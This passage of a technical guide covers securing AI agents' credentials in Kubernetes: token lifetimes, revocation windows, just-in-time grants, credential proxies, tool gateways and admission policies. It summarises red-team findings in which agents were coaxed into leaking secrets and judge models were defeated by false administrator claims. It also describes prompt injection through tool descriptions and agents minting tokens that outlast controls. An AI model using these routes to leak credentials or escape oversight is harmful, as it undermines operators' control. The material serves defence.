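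The extension was still on by default in version 1.35, according to Kubernetes' *kube apiserver*, and it overrides the cluster's maximum lifetime. Item 1.2.30 of a security checklist published by Tenable, a security company, tells operators to turn the extension off, because a stolen token could otherwise remain valid for a long time. Before doing so, they can check the metric `serviceaccount_stale_tokens_total`, which counts uses of tokens that a program should already have replaced. Tokens with an explicit lifetime, such as the 600 seconds above, don't get the extension.

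The API server limits the risk of the extension by also checking that the pod still exists. It rejects a copied token once the pod is gone, even if the token's expiry date is months away. But a harness pod can run for weeks, and during that time the copy works as well as the original.

Tokens that somebody requests by hand can last much longer. Red Hat's feature request *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration* reports that the default maximum in OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, is 2³² seconds, or about 136 years. It adds that administrators can't track these tokens because the cluster doesn't store them. A token requested without a link to a pod also stays valid after the pod is deleted. An agent that can create tokens could therefore give itself one that outlasts every control on its pod. Podala Narasimha excludes the permission to create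 tokens, `serviceaccounts/token`, from agents' Roles.

### What deleting the pod does to the token

When the API server receives a token, it verifies the signature, audience and expiry time. It then looks up the service account and the pod, and rejects the request if either no longer exists or if the pod's `uid` does not match the one in the token.

Deletion takes time, however. If an operator deletes the harness pod at 12:00:00, Kubernetes gives the pod a grace period to shut down, normally 30 seconds, and records a `deletionTimestamp` of 12:00:30. If the harness exits after five seconds, the pod's record usually disappears soon afterwards, and the token stops working. But the record can remain for much longer, for example because the node has lost contact with the control plane, or because of a finalizer, a marker that blocks removal until another program has cleaned up. Even then, the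 API server rejects the token from 12:01:30, because Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* sets the limit at 60 seconds after the `deletionTimestamp`.

The 60 seconds therefore normally run from the end of the grace period, not from the delete request. With a 10-minute grace period, a token could keep working for up to 11 minutes after the operator deletes the pod, so agents' pods should have short grace periods.

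Deleting the pod doesn't necessarily end the agent's access. If the pod belongs to a Deployment, the replacement pod receives its own valid token for the same service account.

Kubernetes can't revoke an individual token, because it keeps no list of the tokens it has issued. According to the documentation, an operator can delete and recreate the service account, which gives it a new `uid` and invalidates every earlier token. This helps if somebody has stolen a token from an agent that should keep working. It doesn't stop the agent, because RoleBindings refer to accounts by name, so the new account regains the old permissions. To stop the agent's access to the API server, an operator can remove the RoleBinding or delete the account without recreating it.

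#### Services that verify the token offline

A service outside the API server can verify a token in two ways. It can send the token to the API server in a TokenReview request, and the API server makes the same checks on the pod and the account as it would for a token presented to it directly. Or the service can download the cluster's public keys and verify the signature, audience and expiry time itself. This offline method is faster and keeps working when the API server is down.

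Deleting a pod doesn't change the signed tokens already issued to it. If the tool gateway verifies a one-hour token offline, and an operator deletes the pod five minutes after the token was issued, the gateway can keep accepting a copy of the token for another 55 minutes. Kubernetes recommends TokenReview for services that need to know whether a token's pod still exists. An operator who can't avoid offline verification can shorten this window by requesting tokens with the minimum lifetime of ten minutes.

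Offline verifiers must also check the audience so that they reject the automatically mounted token, which is meant only for the API server. A verifier that checks only the signature and expiry time might accept that token for a year, even after the pod is gone.

### Short-lived tokens and standing access

Suppose the harness has a ten-minute token, and the kubelet renews it every eight minutes. The pod receives 5,400 short-lived tokens in 30 days, but the agent has standing access because it has permission to restart checkout throughout that time.

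Short lifetimes are still useful because a token that ends up in a log file or a crash report has probably expired by the time anybody finds it. But an attacker who has injected instructions into the agent doesn't need to steal a token, because the harness will use the current one on the attacker's behalf. The harness will also use the current token for an agent stuck in a runaway loop. A simple test for standing access is whether the agent could restart checkout with no incident open.

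With just-in-time access, an agent gets a permission only when a task requires it and loses it when the task ends. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that standing permissions suit agents badly because nobody knows in advance which tools or objects a task will require, so an operator has to grant permissions for every possibility. They propose that the agent's attempted action should trigger the grant.

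A request for a just-in-time credential has to name the task and the exact action, such as restarting `checkout` for a particular incident. A person or a policy engine then decides whether to approve it. The agent can't decide, because an agent compromised by prompt injection would approve its own requests. The grant should cover only that action, and it should expire automatically because people forget to remove temporary permissions.

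The agent also needs a way to prove its identity before it has been granted any authority. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox and resolve it with two credentials. The agent always holds the first, which proves its identity, and receives the second, which authorizes it to act, only after a decision to grant it. The identity credential can be an ordinary renewed token, as long as it lets the agent do little more than request the second.

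It is harder to decide how narrow each grant should be. If each grant covers a single call, an agent that needs 50 calls has to ask 50 times, which makes the careless approvals that NVIDIA warns about more likely. If a grant covers a whole task, someone has to translate "fix the checkout errors" into permitted operations. Surapani and colleagues note that no widely used vocabulary expresses a task's purpose in a form that the receiving systems can enforce. They argue for just-in-time access, but their paper is a literature review and doesn't measure how much harm such access prevents.

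### Cloud credentials

The harness may also need access to a cloud service, such as Amazon's model service. Operators used to give programs a permanent key for this, but all three large cloud providers now let a pod exchange its Kubernetes identity for temporary credentials.

On Amazon's EKS, a pod can get temporary cloud credentials through IAM Roles for Service Accounts. The kubelet mounts a token whose audience is Amazon's token service. Amazon's client library sends the token to that service and requests a particular cloud role. The service verifies the token's signature with the cluster's public keys, checks that the role's trust policy allows this service account, and returns the credentials. With a newer option, EKS Pod Identity, the operator records in EKS which service account may use which role, and a program on the node helps exchange the token for credentials.

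Microsoft Entra Workload ID works much like the first method. The operator registers a "federated credential" that names the cluster and the service account, and Entra returns an access token when it receives a matching Kubernetes token. On Google's GKE, the client library gets its access token from a metadata server on the node, which carries out the exchange. Google's access policy can name the Kubernetes service account directly.

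Podala Narasimha points out that these arrangements store the link between account and role in different places, so different teams control it. He recommends that the platform team own the link on every provider. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own namespace might be able to give its account a more powerful cloud role by changing an annotation, a piece of text attached to the account's record.

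The exchange removes the permanent key, but it doesn't make access just-in-time, because the client library repeats the exchange whenever the credentials are about to expire. The new credentials also have a separate expiry time, which the cloud provider sets, and they can outlive the pod. An operator should look up and record their lifetime for every role an agent can use.

### SPIFFE identities

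A Kubernetes token is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it. A certificate with a private key is harder to misuse, because its holder must prove possession of the key at each connection and the key never crosses the network. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is a standard for giving workloads such certificates, including those in other clusters or outside Kubernetes. SPIRE is software that issues them.

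A SPIRE agent on each node identifies the pod a process belongs to. If the pod matches a registered entry, the SPIRE server signs a certificate for an identity that might contain the namespace `agents` and the account `checkout-agent`. A helper program in the pod fetches the certificate and replaces it before it expires. When the harness connects to another service, each presents its certificate to the other, and the receiving service decides what the harness's identity may do.

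Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes a two-week trial of an early version of Kagenti, a platform that automatically adds SPIFFE identities to agents' pods. The engineer who ran it didn't have to manage certificates or store API keys. Agents in one namespace could call each other, while a test pod from an unauthorised namespace was disconnected before it could send a request. The trial didn't test how quickly an agent loses access after an operator withdraws its identity.

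Red Hat describes Kubernetes tokens as long-lived by default, in contrast to SPIFFE certificates. This matches a token's actual lifetime when the one-year extension is on, but it doesn't apply to tokens with an explicit lifetime. Kubernetes is also developing its own pod certificates, which last 24 hours by default and at least one hour. In version 1.36, an administrator still had to turn the feature on.

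As with tokens, a certificate that renews automatically gives the agent standing access. The certificate works well for proving the agent's identity when it requests a temporary permission.

### Leases from a secrets manager

Many databases don't accept Kubernetes tokens or SPIFFE certificates and want a username and password. A secrets manager such as HashiCorp's Vault can create these on demand. Suppose the checkout agent needs to read the payments database to diagnose a fault:

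1. The harness sends Vault a Kubernetes token whose audience is `vault`.
2. Vault verifies the token, for example through TokenReview, and looks up what this account may request.
3. Vault creates a new database user with a random password and read access to the relevant tables.
4. It returns the password with a lease, a record of when the access ends.
5. When the lease ends, Vault deletes the database user.

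Deleting the user removes access at the database itself, so any copies of the password stop working. An operator can also revoke the lease early. However, Vault must be able to reach the database to delete the user, and some databases let open connections continue after the deletion. An operator should test both cases before relying on a lease in an emergency.

The harness can often renew a lease up to some maximum, and usually request a new one. If Vault grants every request from the agent's account, the agent has standing access again, with a new password each time. Access is just-in-time only if Vault, or a service in front of it, first checks that a task needs the database.

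Storing an ordinary password in a secrets manager doesn't make it short-lived. A tool such as the External Secrets Operator, which copies values from a secrets manager into Kubernetes Secrets, can deliver a password that nobody has changed for years.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

All the credentials described so far identify the agent. If a junior employee asks the agent to do something that only senior staff may do, the receiving system receives the request under the agent's identity and may allow it. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its user uses that authority on the user's behalf.

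OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, addresses this with token exchange. The user signs in and gets a token. A gateway sends this token, along with the agent's, to an authorisation server, which checks that the agent may act for the user and returns a new token with fewer permissions. Its main contents might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {"sub": "checkout-agent"},
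  "aud": "restart-tool",
  "scope": "deployments.restart",
  "exp": 1791375000
}
```

The `sub` claim names the user and the `act` claim names the agent. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool allows an action only if both have permission for it. The Kubernetes API has its own way to do this, called impersonation. A caller with a special permission adds the user's name to a request, the API server applies that user's permissions, and the audit log records both identities. The operator must restrict which users the agent can name, because otherwise the agent could name an administrator.

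A scope such as `deployments.restart` doesn't specify which deployment to restart, how many times or for which incident. Surapani and colleagues make the same criticism of OAuth scopes in general. They mention an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can carry details of a single transaction, but something still has to derive those details from what the user asked for.

When an alert starts the task, it is also unclear which user to name. The on-call engineer who approves a restart has agreed to one action, and probably didn't mean to lend the agent all their permissions. Token exchange fits best when a person gave the agent the task. When an alert started it, a token for a service account with narrow permissions and a separate record of the approval are easier to reason about.

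### Comparing the credentials

Surapani and colleagues compare a similar set of credentials and conclude that none is sufficient alone. An agent is likely to hold several of the credentials below at once, and an operator who withdraws its access has to deal with each one.

| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | How to withdraw it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically mounted Kubernetes token | Everything the account may do at the API server | One hour nominally, up to one year with the default extension; automatic renewal | Delete the pod or the account |
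| Kubernetes token with its own audience | One named service | One hour by default, ten minutes at least; automatic renewal | Delete the pod or the account; offline verifiers accept it until it expires |
| Kubernetes token tied to a Secret | The chosen service and account | As requested, ten minutes at least; no automatic renewal | Delete the Secret; offline verifiers accept it until it expires |
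| Temporary cloud credentials | One cloud role | Depends on the provider and the role; automatic renewal | Restrict the role; breaking its link to the account only stops new exchanges |
| SPIFFE certificate | Identity only; each service sets the permissions | Set in SPIRE; automatic renewal | Block the identity at each service; removing its SPIRE entry only stops renewal |
| Secrets-manager lease | One account in the target system | The lease term, often renewable up to a maximum | Revoke the lease |
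| Exchanged OAuth token | One service and set of scopes, for one user and agent | Set by the authorisation server | Revoke it at the server, if the receiving service checks there |

The token tied to a Secret (third row) is the most useful for building just-in-time access inside a cluster, because an operator can revoke it without stopping the agent or affecting its other tokens.

### One restart, from request to removal

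The Role described earlier lets the checkout agent edit the `checkout` deployment at any time. To make this access just-in-time, the operator removes `patch` from that Role, leaves the read permissions, and gives the permission to edit the deployment to a second service account, `checkout-restarter`. No pod runs under this account, so the kubelet never requests a token for it.

The operator also sets up a small service, the broker, which contains no language model. It may request tokens for `checkout-restarter` and no other account. A restart then proceeds like this:

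1. At 14:05, the harness asks the broker to restart `checkout` and gives the number of the incident. It identifies itself with a ten-minute token meant only for the broker.
2. The broker checks that the incident is open, that it concerns checkout and that nobody has restarted the service in the last 30 minutes.
3. The broker shows the on-call engineer the exact change. The engineer approves it at 14:07.
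4. The broker creates an empty Secret named `restart-4821` and requests a token tied to it.
5. The harness uses this token to send the restart to the API server, which accepts it.
6. The broker sees that the deployment has changed and deletes the Secret at 14:07:20. The API server stops accepting the token, although it had more than nine minutes left.

Typed by hand, the request for the token would be:

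```bash
kubectl create token checkout-restarter \
  --namespace restart-grants \
  --duration 10m \
  --bound-object-kind Secret \
  --bound-object-name restart-4821
```

If the broker crashes after step 4, nobody deletes the Secret, but the token still expires at 14:17, when its ten minutes are up. RoleBindings have no expiry time, so if the broker instead gave the agent's own account a temporary RoleBinding and crashed before removing it, the agent would keep the permission until somebody noticed.

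Approvals also need limits. Podala Narasimha makes each approval expire and ties it to a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool and its exact arguments. An agent with approval to restart checkout then can't use it for a different change or save it for the next day.

This arrangement also interrupts a runaway restart loop, because the second restart requires a new request and the broker refuses it under the 30-minute rule. However, it delays restarts. Here, the service waited two minutes for an engineer. In a test environment, the operator could avoid this delay by letting the broker approve restarts by itself.

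During the 20 seconds it works, the token allows repeated restarts and any other edit to the deployment, so the operator still needs an admission policy that covers the new account. Podala Narasimha's example policy applies only to accounts in the namespace `agents`, so it would not cover requests from `checkout-restarter` in `restart-grants`. To limit the agent to one restart, the broker would have to keep the token and send the request itself.

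The separate namespace limits what somebody who took over the broker could do with its permissions. The broker has to create Secrets, and a Secret of a certain type makes Kubernetes generate a permanent token for any account in the same namespace. If the broker created Secrets in `agents`, an attacker might obtain permanent tokens for every agent. The `restart-grants` namespace contains little besides the `checkout-restarter` account, and an admission policy can reject that type of Secret there. The broker still has a standing ability to get checkout restarted, which the agent no longer has, but unlike the agent, the broker runs fixed code that the operator can review.

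## Credential proxies and tool gateways: acting without holding the secret

If the broker in the restart example kept its token and sent the restart request itself, the agent could get the service restarted without holding a credential it could leak.

In the Help Net Security interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes how long a credential lives from whether the agent ever holds it. A short lifetime limits how long a leaked copy is useful. A credential proxy is a service that adds the secret to an agent's outgoing request, so the agent never holds it. Thakker recommends combining short lifetimes with a proxy. If a service accepts only a permanent key, a proxy is the only way to keep that key from the agent.

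He also warns about agents that hold a short-lived access token next to the refresh token that renews it. The refresh token is a long-lived secret, and anyone who copies it can keep obtaining new access tokens.

### What NVIDIA's red team found

NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, spent six months on agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. According to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026), the agents the team could exploit typically shared the same weaknesses: no control over who could use the agent, tools that ran arbitrary code, unrestricted outbound network access, and secrets in plain text.

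Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. If an agent could run commands, the testers could get it to print its environment variables, where operators often put keys. The testers also found tokens in code repositories, command histories and configuration files.

Egress controls made the attacks slower and less reliable because the testers had to do everything through the agent's chat. They could often still extract secrets by leading the agent towards them in small steps. The network policy worked as intended, but it allowed chat traffic, so the agent could disclose a secret it had access to.

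Many operators relied on a system prompt that forbade risky behaviour, or on a second model that judged the agent's actions. The testers defeated both, sometimes just by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging. NVIDIA therefore recommends fixed rules outside the model as the first line of defence. The post doesn't give the number of agents tested or the share that leaked secrets, so it shows how these leaks happen but not how common they are.

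### One request through a credential proxy

Suppose the checkout agent needs to add a note to an incident tracker that accepts only a permanent API key:

1. The harness sends the request to the proxy with a meaningless placeholder where the key belongs. It identifies itself with a ten-minute token or a SPIFFE certificate.
2. The proxy checks this identity and looks up the agent's rules. They let this agent add notes at `incidents.example.com` and nothing else there.
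3. The proxy decrypts the request to check it against the rules and refuses it if none matches.
4. The proxy fetches the key from a secrets manager. If the tracker supported short-lived credentials, the proxy would obtain one for this call instead.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request to the tracker over a new encrypted connection.
6. The proxy logs the agent, the destination and the result, and returns the tracker's response.

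To decrypt the request, the proxy must present a certificate that the harness accepts as the tracker's. *Credential Bindings*, a page in the documentation for the Kubernetes management product Lens, describes a temporary certificate signed by a certificate authority inside the sandbox. A program that accepts only the tracker's original certificate will refuse to connect.

The proxy must also check that it is sending the key to the real tracker. Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, adds a secret only if the connection is encrypted and the server has a valid certificate from a public certificate authority.

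The response can also leak the key, because some debugging pages repeat the request they received, including the key. Varlock removes copies of the key from responses but misses partial or re-encoded ones, so its documentation advises operators to send secrets only to servers they trust not to return them.

A proxy also makes it easier to change a key. Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, says its proxy starts using a new value within a minute, without any change to the agent.

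Credential proxies and tool gateways don't help if the agent can find another credential. Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* argues that access checks depend on the sandbox, because an agent outside one may reach credentials and network connections that bypass the checks.

### OpenShell and Docker

NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in sandboxes, uses placeholders in this way. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, a variable such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` in the agent's environment holds only a placeholder. The proxy substitutes the real token when the placeholder appears in a request's headers or address. It rejects any request in which it detects a placeholder it can't resolve. If the operator hasn't configured the proxy to decrypt a connection, the placeholder goes through unchanged and the call fails at the other end.

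NVIDIA's *Providers v2* describes a newer version that can also renew short-lived tokens. This version keeps the refresh token outside the sandbox, which avoids the problem Thakker warns about, and it refuses to use expired credentials.

NVIDIA describes a supervisor that runs inside each sandbox workload, starts the agent as a restricted process, and enforces the rules on network traffic and credentials. A script that broke out of the restricted process could therefore attack the supervisor, which handles the secrets. Thakker similarly argues that a vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret.

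Docker keeps the credential on the host, outside the sandbox. When a request is for a service declared in the operator's configuration, Docker's proxy replaces whatever is in the key's header with the operator's key. This also stops an agent from using an attacker's key to send data to the attacker's account with the model provider, provided that key is in the same header.

### How a tool gateway decides on a call

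A credential proxy handles web requests, and a request's address often gives little information about its effect. A tool gateway receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can apply more specific rules. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and using tools. Podala Narasimha puts the gateway between the agent and its tool servers, the programs that carry out the calls and hold the credentials.

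For each call, the gateway sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool, the arguments and details of the session to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules. With Podala Narasimha's example rules, the checkout agent would get these decisions:

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read logs in `prod-payments` | Allow |
| Read logs in a namespace outside the agent's scope | Refuse |
| Restart `checkout` | Hold for approval |
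| Scale `checkout` to 6 copies | Hold for approval |
| Scale `checkout` to 0 copies | Refuse |
| Propose a change in an approved code repository | Allow |

The two scaling calls use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools couldn't distinguish them. The gateway can allow the last call without asking for approval because a person reviews the proposed change before it takes effect. Podala Narasimha recommends offering such a proposal as an alternative to every tool that changes the cluster directly. Proposals give operators a history of changes and a way to reverse them, but reviewing one takes longer than approving a restart.

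The gateway refuses any call that no rule covers. The example rules cover restarts only in namespaces whose names begin with `prod-`, so the gateway would refuse a restart in a development namespace, even though Podala Narasimha's own permissions table allows agents to perform such restarts automatically. The mistake is harmless here, but a similar one could just as easily allow too much.

Google recommends automated tests for such rules. In its demonstration, reported in Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, a customer with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund from an AI support agent. A prompt that forbids oversized refunds might fail after a prompt injection or a model update. A gateway that checks the refund against a fixed limit rejects it regardless of the model's output.

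The gateway can also detect changes to tool descriptions. A model reads each tool's description to decide when to use it, and a tool server could add malicious instructions to the description months after an operator approved it. Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a hash of the approved description and blocks the server if the hash changes. This doesn't catch a server that leaves the description unchanged and puts the instructions in its results.

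### Binding an approval to one call

When the checkout agent requests a restart, the gateway holds the call and shows the on-call engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The engineer should give the arguments and the preview more weight than the reason, because a compromised agent can invent a convincing one.

The gateway ties the approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, and recomputes the hash before forwarding the call. If the engineer approves the restart at 14:07 and approvals last five minutes, the gateway forwards that exact call until 14:12 and refuses any other, such as a restart of a different service.

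The gateway also has to mark each approval as used, because an identical restart call at 14:10 would have the same hash and pass the check again. It should also check that the deployment hasn't changed since the approval, since a colleague might have released a new version at 14:08 that the engineer never considered. Kubernetes gives each deployment a `generation` number that rises whenever its specification changes, so the gateway can include this number in the approval and refuse the call if it no longer matches.

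Holding one call doesn't necessarily hold others that the agent sent at the same time.

### The second check at the API server

If an attacker steals a token for `checkout-restarter`, the account allowed to edit the deployment, and connects straight to the API server, the gateway's rules no longer apply. The API server still runs its admission policies, which, according to the Kubernetes documentation, apply to every request to create, change or delete an object.

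Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a way to write such rules as short expressions that the API server evaluates itself. This policy lets the account restart pods but not change what they run or how many there are:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: restart-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
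    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: restarter-account
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:restart-grants:checkout-restarter'
  validations:
  - expression: object.spec.replicas == oldObject.spec.replicas
    message: this account may not change the number of copies
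  - expression: object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec
    message: this account may not change what the pods run
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: restart-only
spec:
  policyName: restart-only
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
```

`oldObject` is the deployment as it stands, and `object` is the deployment as the request would leave it. An ordinary restart changes only an annotation on the pod template, so it passes both comparisons. Scaling to zero fails the first, and changing the container image fails the second. A request can still change other fields, such as the update strategy, unless the operator adds comparisons for them.

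The policy has no effect without the binding in the second half. The binding's `Deny` action makes the API server refuse a request that breaks a rule. With `Audit` alone, the API server records the violation but lets the request through, so an operator who starts with `Audit` as a trial has to remember to switch to `Deny`. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the API server rejects a request if it can't evaluate a rule.

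Podala Narasimha's policy against scaling to zero also covers `deployments/scale`, the separate interface that `kubectl scale` uses. However, his rule accepts a request with no `replicas` value, and Kubernetes may omit that value from a scaling request when it is zero. Operators who use the rule should test it with `kubectl scale --replicas=0`.

Policies that identify the caller by name can also miss requests that use impersonation. If a tool server impersonates the user Dana, the policy receives Dana's name instead of the agent's, so a rule for agents' accounts doesn't apply.

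Admission policies can't restrict reads, so an attacker with a stolen token can read everything that RBAC allows the account to read. The policy above also can't check whether an engineer approved a restart or how many restarts came before it, so the attacker could keep restarting checkout until the token stops working. Kubernetes doesn't apply admission policies to policies or bindings of their own type, because a mistake could lock administrators out. RBAC therefore has to keep agents from editing them.

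Podala Narasimha deliberately duplicates some rules in the gateway and the API server. The gateway can base decisions on the user and the session, while the API server's check also covers calls that bypass the gateway. Neither covers a request that goes directly to a kubelet or a cloud API.

### How an agent can misuse a proxy's authority

If a credential proxy adds a secret to any request an agent sends, a hijacked agent can misuse the secret without stealing it. For example, the agent could send a request to delete a GitHub repository, and the proxy would attach the token. This is a confused deputy problem, named after an example the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission gave the file's name as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

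The remedy is to decide which requests may use each credential. OpenShell's newer version has rules for this that can, for example, let an agent read projects but not delete them. But according to the *Providers v2* documentation, whose sample logs date from May 2026, a credential's listed destinations don't yet restrict which requests can receive it. If the network policy also lets the agent reach a server that an attacker can read, an injected instruction could make the agent send the GitHub placeholder there. The proxy might then replace the placeholder with the real token. Docker's check for a declared service reduces this risk.

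Rules about destinations don't help if the agent misuses a request it is supposed to make. Surapani and colleagues propose that each decision should take into account both whose authority the agent is using and where the content that prompted the action came from. Thakker similarly proposes that once an agent has read untrusted content, it should need approval to send data out or take a consequential action. The checkout agent reads logs that customers can influence, so under Thakker's rule it would need approval for every restart in production.

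### Shared credentials

If 20 agents use one GitHub token through a proxy, GitHub's log shows the same account for all of them. The proxy can record which agent sent each request, but an investigator has to match the two logs. Revoking the token also stops all 20 agents. Giving each agent its own credential is better where the service allows it.

In Google's refund demonstration, each agent signs its own database changes, and the database verifies the signature before accepting them. For production, Google proposes keeping the signing key in a hardware module that never releases it, so the agent can sign without holding the key. The signature identifies the agent and exposes later tampering, but if an agent is tricked into making a wrong refund, its signature will still be valid.

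### Concentrated risk

An attacker who takes over a proxy can use every credential behind it. Thakker acknowledges that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority rather than removing it. He wants the proxy to have the same controls as any other privileged system, including a separate identity for each agent and a list of permitted destinations.

Podala Narasimha's design gives each tool server its own account with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over the server that reads logs can't use it to restart anything. An attacker who takes over the gateway could still send calls to all the tool servers, so the admission policy has to cover their accounts too. Thakker warns against proxies that pass along the caller's own token, because the token can then leak at every step. Token exchange avoids this by giving the next service a narrower token.

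These arguments favour a proxy over giving secrets to agents, as long as the proxy runs outside the agents' sandboxes. The proxy is one more program to attack, but like the broker, it runs fixed code and doesn't take instructions from log files. If it fails, every agent behind it loses access. In the checkout agent's case, an engineer then has to restart the service by hand, so engineers need access that doesn't depend on the proxy.

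### Permitted calls that cause harm

Podala Narasimha acknowledges that policy rules can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. His rules stop the agent from scaling checkout to zero, but if an engineer approves, the agent can still cut 20 copies to one, which could cause nearly the same outage. An operator can add a rule that forbids such a cut by comparing the old and new numbers, but can't anticipate every harmful choice.

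Harm can also build up over many acceptable calls. A gateway that limits each refund to the price of the order, but keeps no record of earlier refunds, could allow 68 refunds of $149 on the same order, a total of $10,132. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on such accumulated effects one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Rate limits help with simple cases like this one, but they don't detect an agent that copies a few customer records a day through calls it is allowed to make.

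## How much an agent can still do after its access is revoked

An operator who discovers that an agent is copying customer records will want to revoke its access. The agent can keep using its credentials until every system that accepts them stops doing so. The time between the operator's decision and that moment is the revocation window.

### Call rate times remaining lifetime

Suppose a service accepts a token until it expires and never checks whether anyone has withdrawn it. The number of calls the agent can still make has a simple upper limit:

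calls after revocation ≤ calls per second × seconds until the token expires

At 10 calls a second, the checkout agent can still make up to 36,000 calls after its access is revoked if it has a fresh one-hour token, or 6,000 if it has a fresh ten-minute token. If the operator revokes access halfway through the token's life, the agent can make half as many. These numbers don't include the calls it made before anybody noticed the problem.

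The limit holds only if renewal has stopped. While the kubelet keeps fetching new tokens for the pod, access continues after each token expires. The limit also depends on something enforcing the 10 calls a second. An attacker with a copy of the token can send requests from many machines at once, limited only by the rate the receiving service allows.

Deleting the agent's pod limits further use of its token at the API server to at most 90 seconds, which is the usual 30-second grace period plus the 60 seconds Kubernetes allows for deleted pods. At 10 calls per second, that is 900 calls. A gateway that verifies tokens offline can accept another 33,000 calls if the token has 55 minutes left. Removing the agent's RoleBinding works faster at the API server but has no effect on the gateway.

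These figures are useful for comparing controls, but they don't measure harm, because a single call can delete a database while 36,000 reads of the same log may do very little damage.

### Four revocation strategies

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), by an engineer at the identity company Okta, treats a token as a cached copy of a permission, which can be out of date. Processors with several cores have a similar problem, because when one core changes a value in memory, the others may keep using old copies. The paper applies four strategies for handling this problem in processors to tokens, and derives a limit on unauthorised operations for each.

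With immediate notice, the authority that issued a credential notifies every holder as soon as it revokes it. Agents can keep using the credential only until the notice reaches them, but a single unreachable agent can hold up the whole process. With check on use, the agent periodically checks with the authority that its credential is still valid. With expiry by time, the credential is an ordinary token with a limited lifetime. With expiry by operation count, the agent has to request a new credential after a fixed number of operations.

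In Parakhin's main simulation, one agent performs 100 operations per tick, a simulated unit of time with no fixed length. The authority revokes the credential at the start, which is the worst case.

| Strategy | Limit on unauthorised operations | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | rate × network delay | 5 ticks | 500 |
| Check on use | rate × (network delay + check interval) | 1 + 23 ticks | 2,400 |
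| Expiry by time | rate × lifetime | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Expiry after a fixed number of operations | the number itself | 50 operations | 50 |

Parakhin ran each strategy ten times and got the same number for that strategy each time, because nothing in this scenario is random. The runs therefore confirm only that the program follows the formulas. Parakhin didn't measure a deployed system, so the runs don't test whether the formulas describe a real one.

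The paper's headline result, a 120-fold reduction (6,000 divided by 50), depends on the chosen settings. With a lifetime of 5 ticks, expiry by time would have allowed 500 operations, the same as immediate notice. The figure for check on use assumes a network delay of 1 tick, although the paper lists 5 for this scenario. A delay of 5 ticks would give 2,800.

The ranking changes with slower agents. In a banking scenario, ten agents in a three-level delegation chain each act about every other tick. Immediate notice allowed 14.9 unauthorised operations on average, expiry by time 29.9, the operation limit 32.3 and check on use 35.3. These settings favour expiry by time because the tokens had only 20 of their 120 ticks left when the authority revoked them. The operation limit does poorly because an agent this slow needs about 120 ticks to use up its budget of 60 operations.

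In the third scenario, an automatic trust score triggers the revocation after an agent starts to behave oddly. Check on use allowed 10.8 operations, the operation limit 16 and immediate notice 108. Expiry by time allowed almost 3,000, but Parakhin gave those tokens a lifetime of 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so none could expire.

### Credentials that expire after a number of operations

Suppose the checkout agent gets a credential that is good for 50 operations. If it has used 30 when the operator revokes its access, it can perform 20 more before it needs a new credential, which the authority will refuse to issue. This design is attractive because a faster agent reaches the limit sooner but doesn't get any extra operations.

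Lower limits require more requests to the authority. According to Parakhin, 2% of operations need an extra request with a limit of 50, and 10% do with a limit of 10. At full speed, the checkout agent would need a new credential every five seconds.

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own operations, but a compromised agent could ignore the count, so in practice the receiving service has to keep it. If five services accept the same credential and count separately, a limit of 50 operations allows up to 250. A gateway that handles every call can keep a single count, but it could instead keep a list of agents whose access has been revoked and refuse their next call. Operation limits therefore make most sense for a service that can count locally but can't contact the authority on each call.

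A credential with an operation limit also needs an expiry time. Otherwise, an agent that sits idle for three weeks will still have a working credential.

Parakhin's limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with 20 permissions and a budget of 50 operations for each could perform 1,000 operations. Parakhin concedes that a compromised agent might choose the 50 operations that do the most damage, and that withdrawing a credential doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a cached result can remain available after access to its source ends. The natural limit for a restart is one operation, which a broker can enforce if it sends the request itself.

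### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

Revocation gets harder when an agent hands sub-tasks to helper agents that have their own credentials. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that an operator can revoke an agent while one of its descendants is offline, and that the descendant may later present a permission it had cached.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, makes each helper's credential depend on a regular signal from its parent, the agent that started it. With the recommended settings, this works as follows:

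1. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short message that identifies the current time period, and sends it to its helpers. This is the heartbeat.
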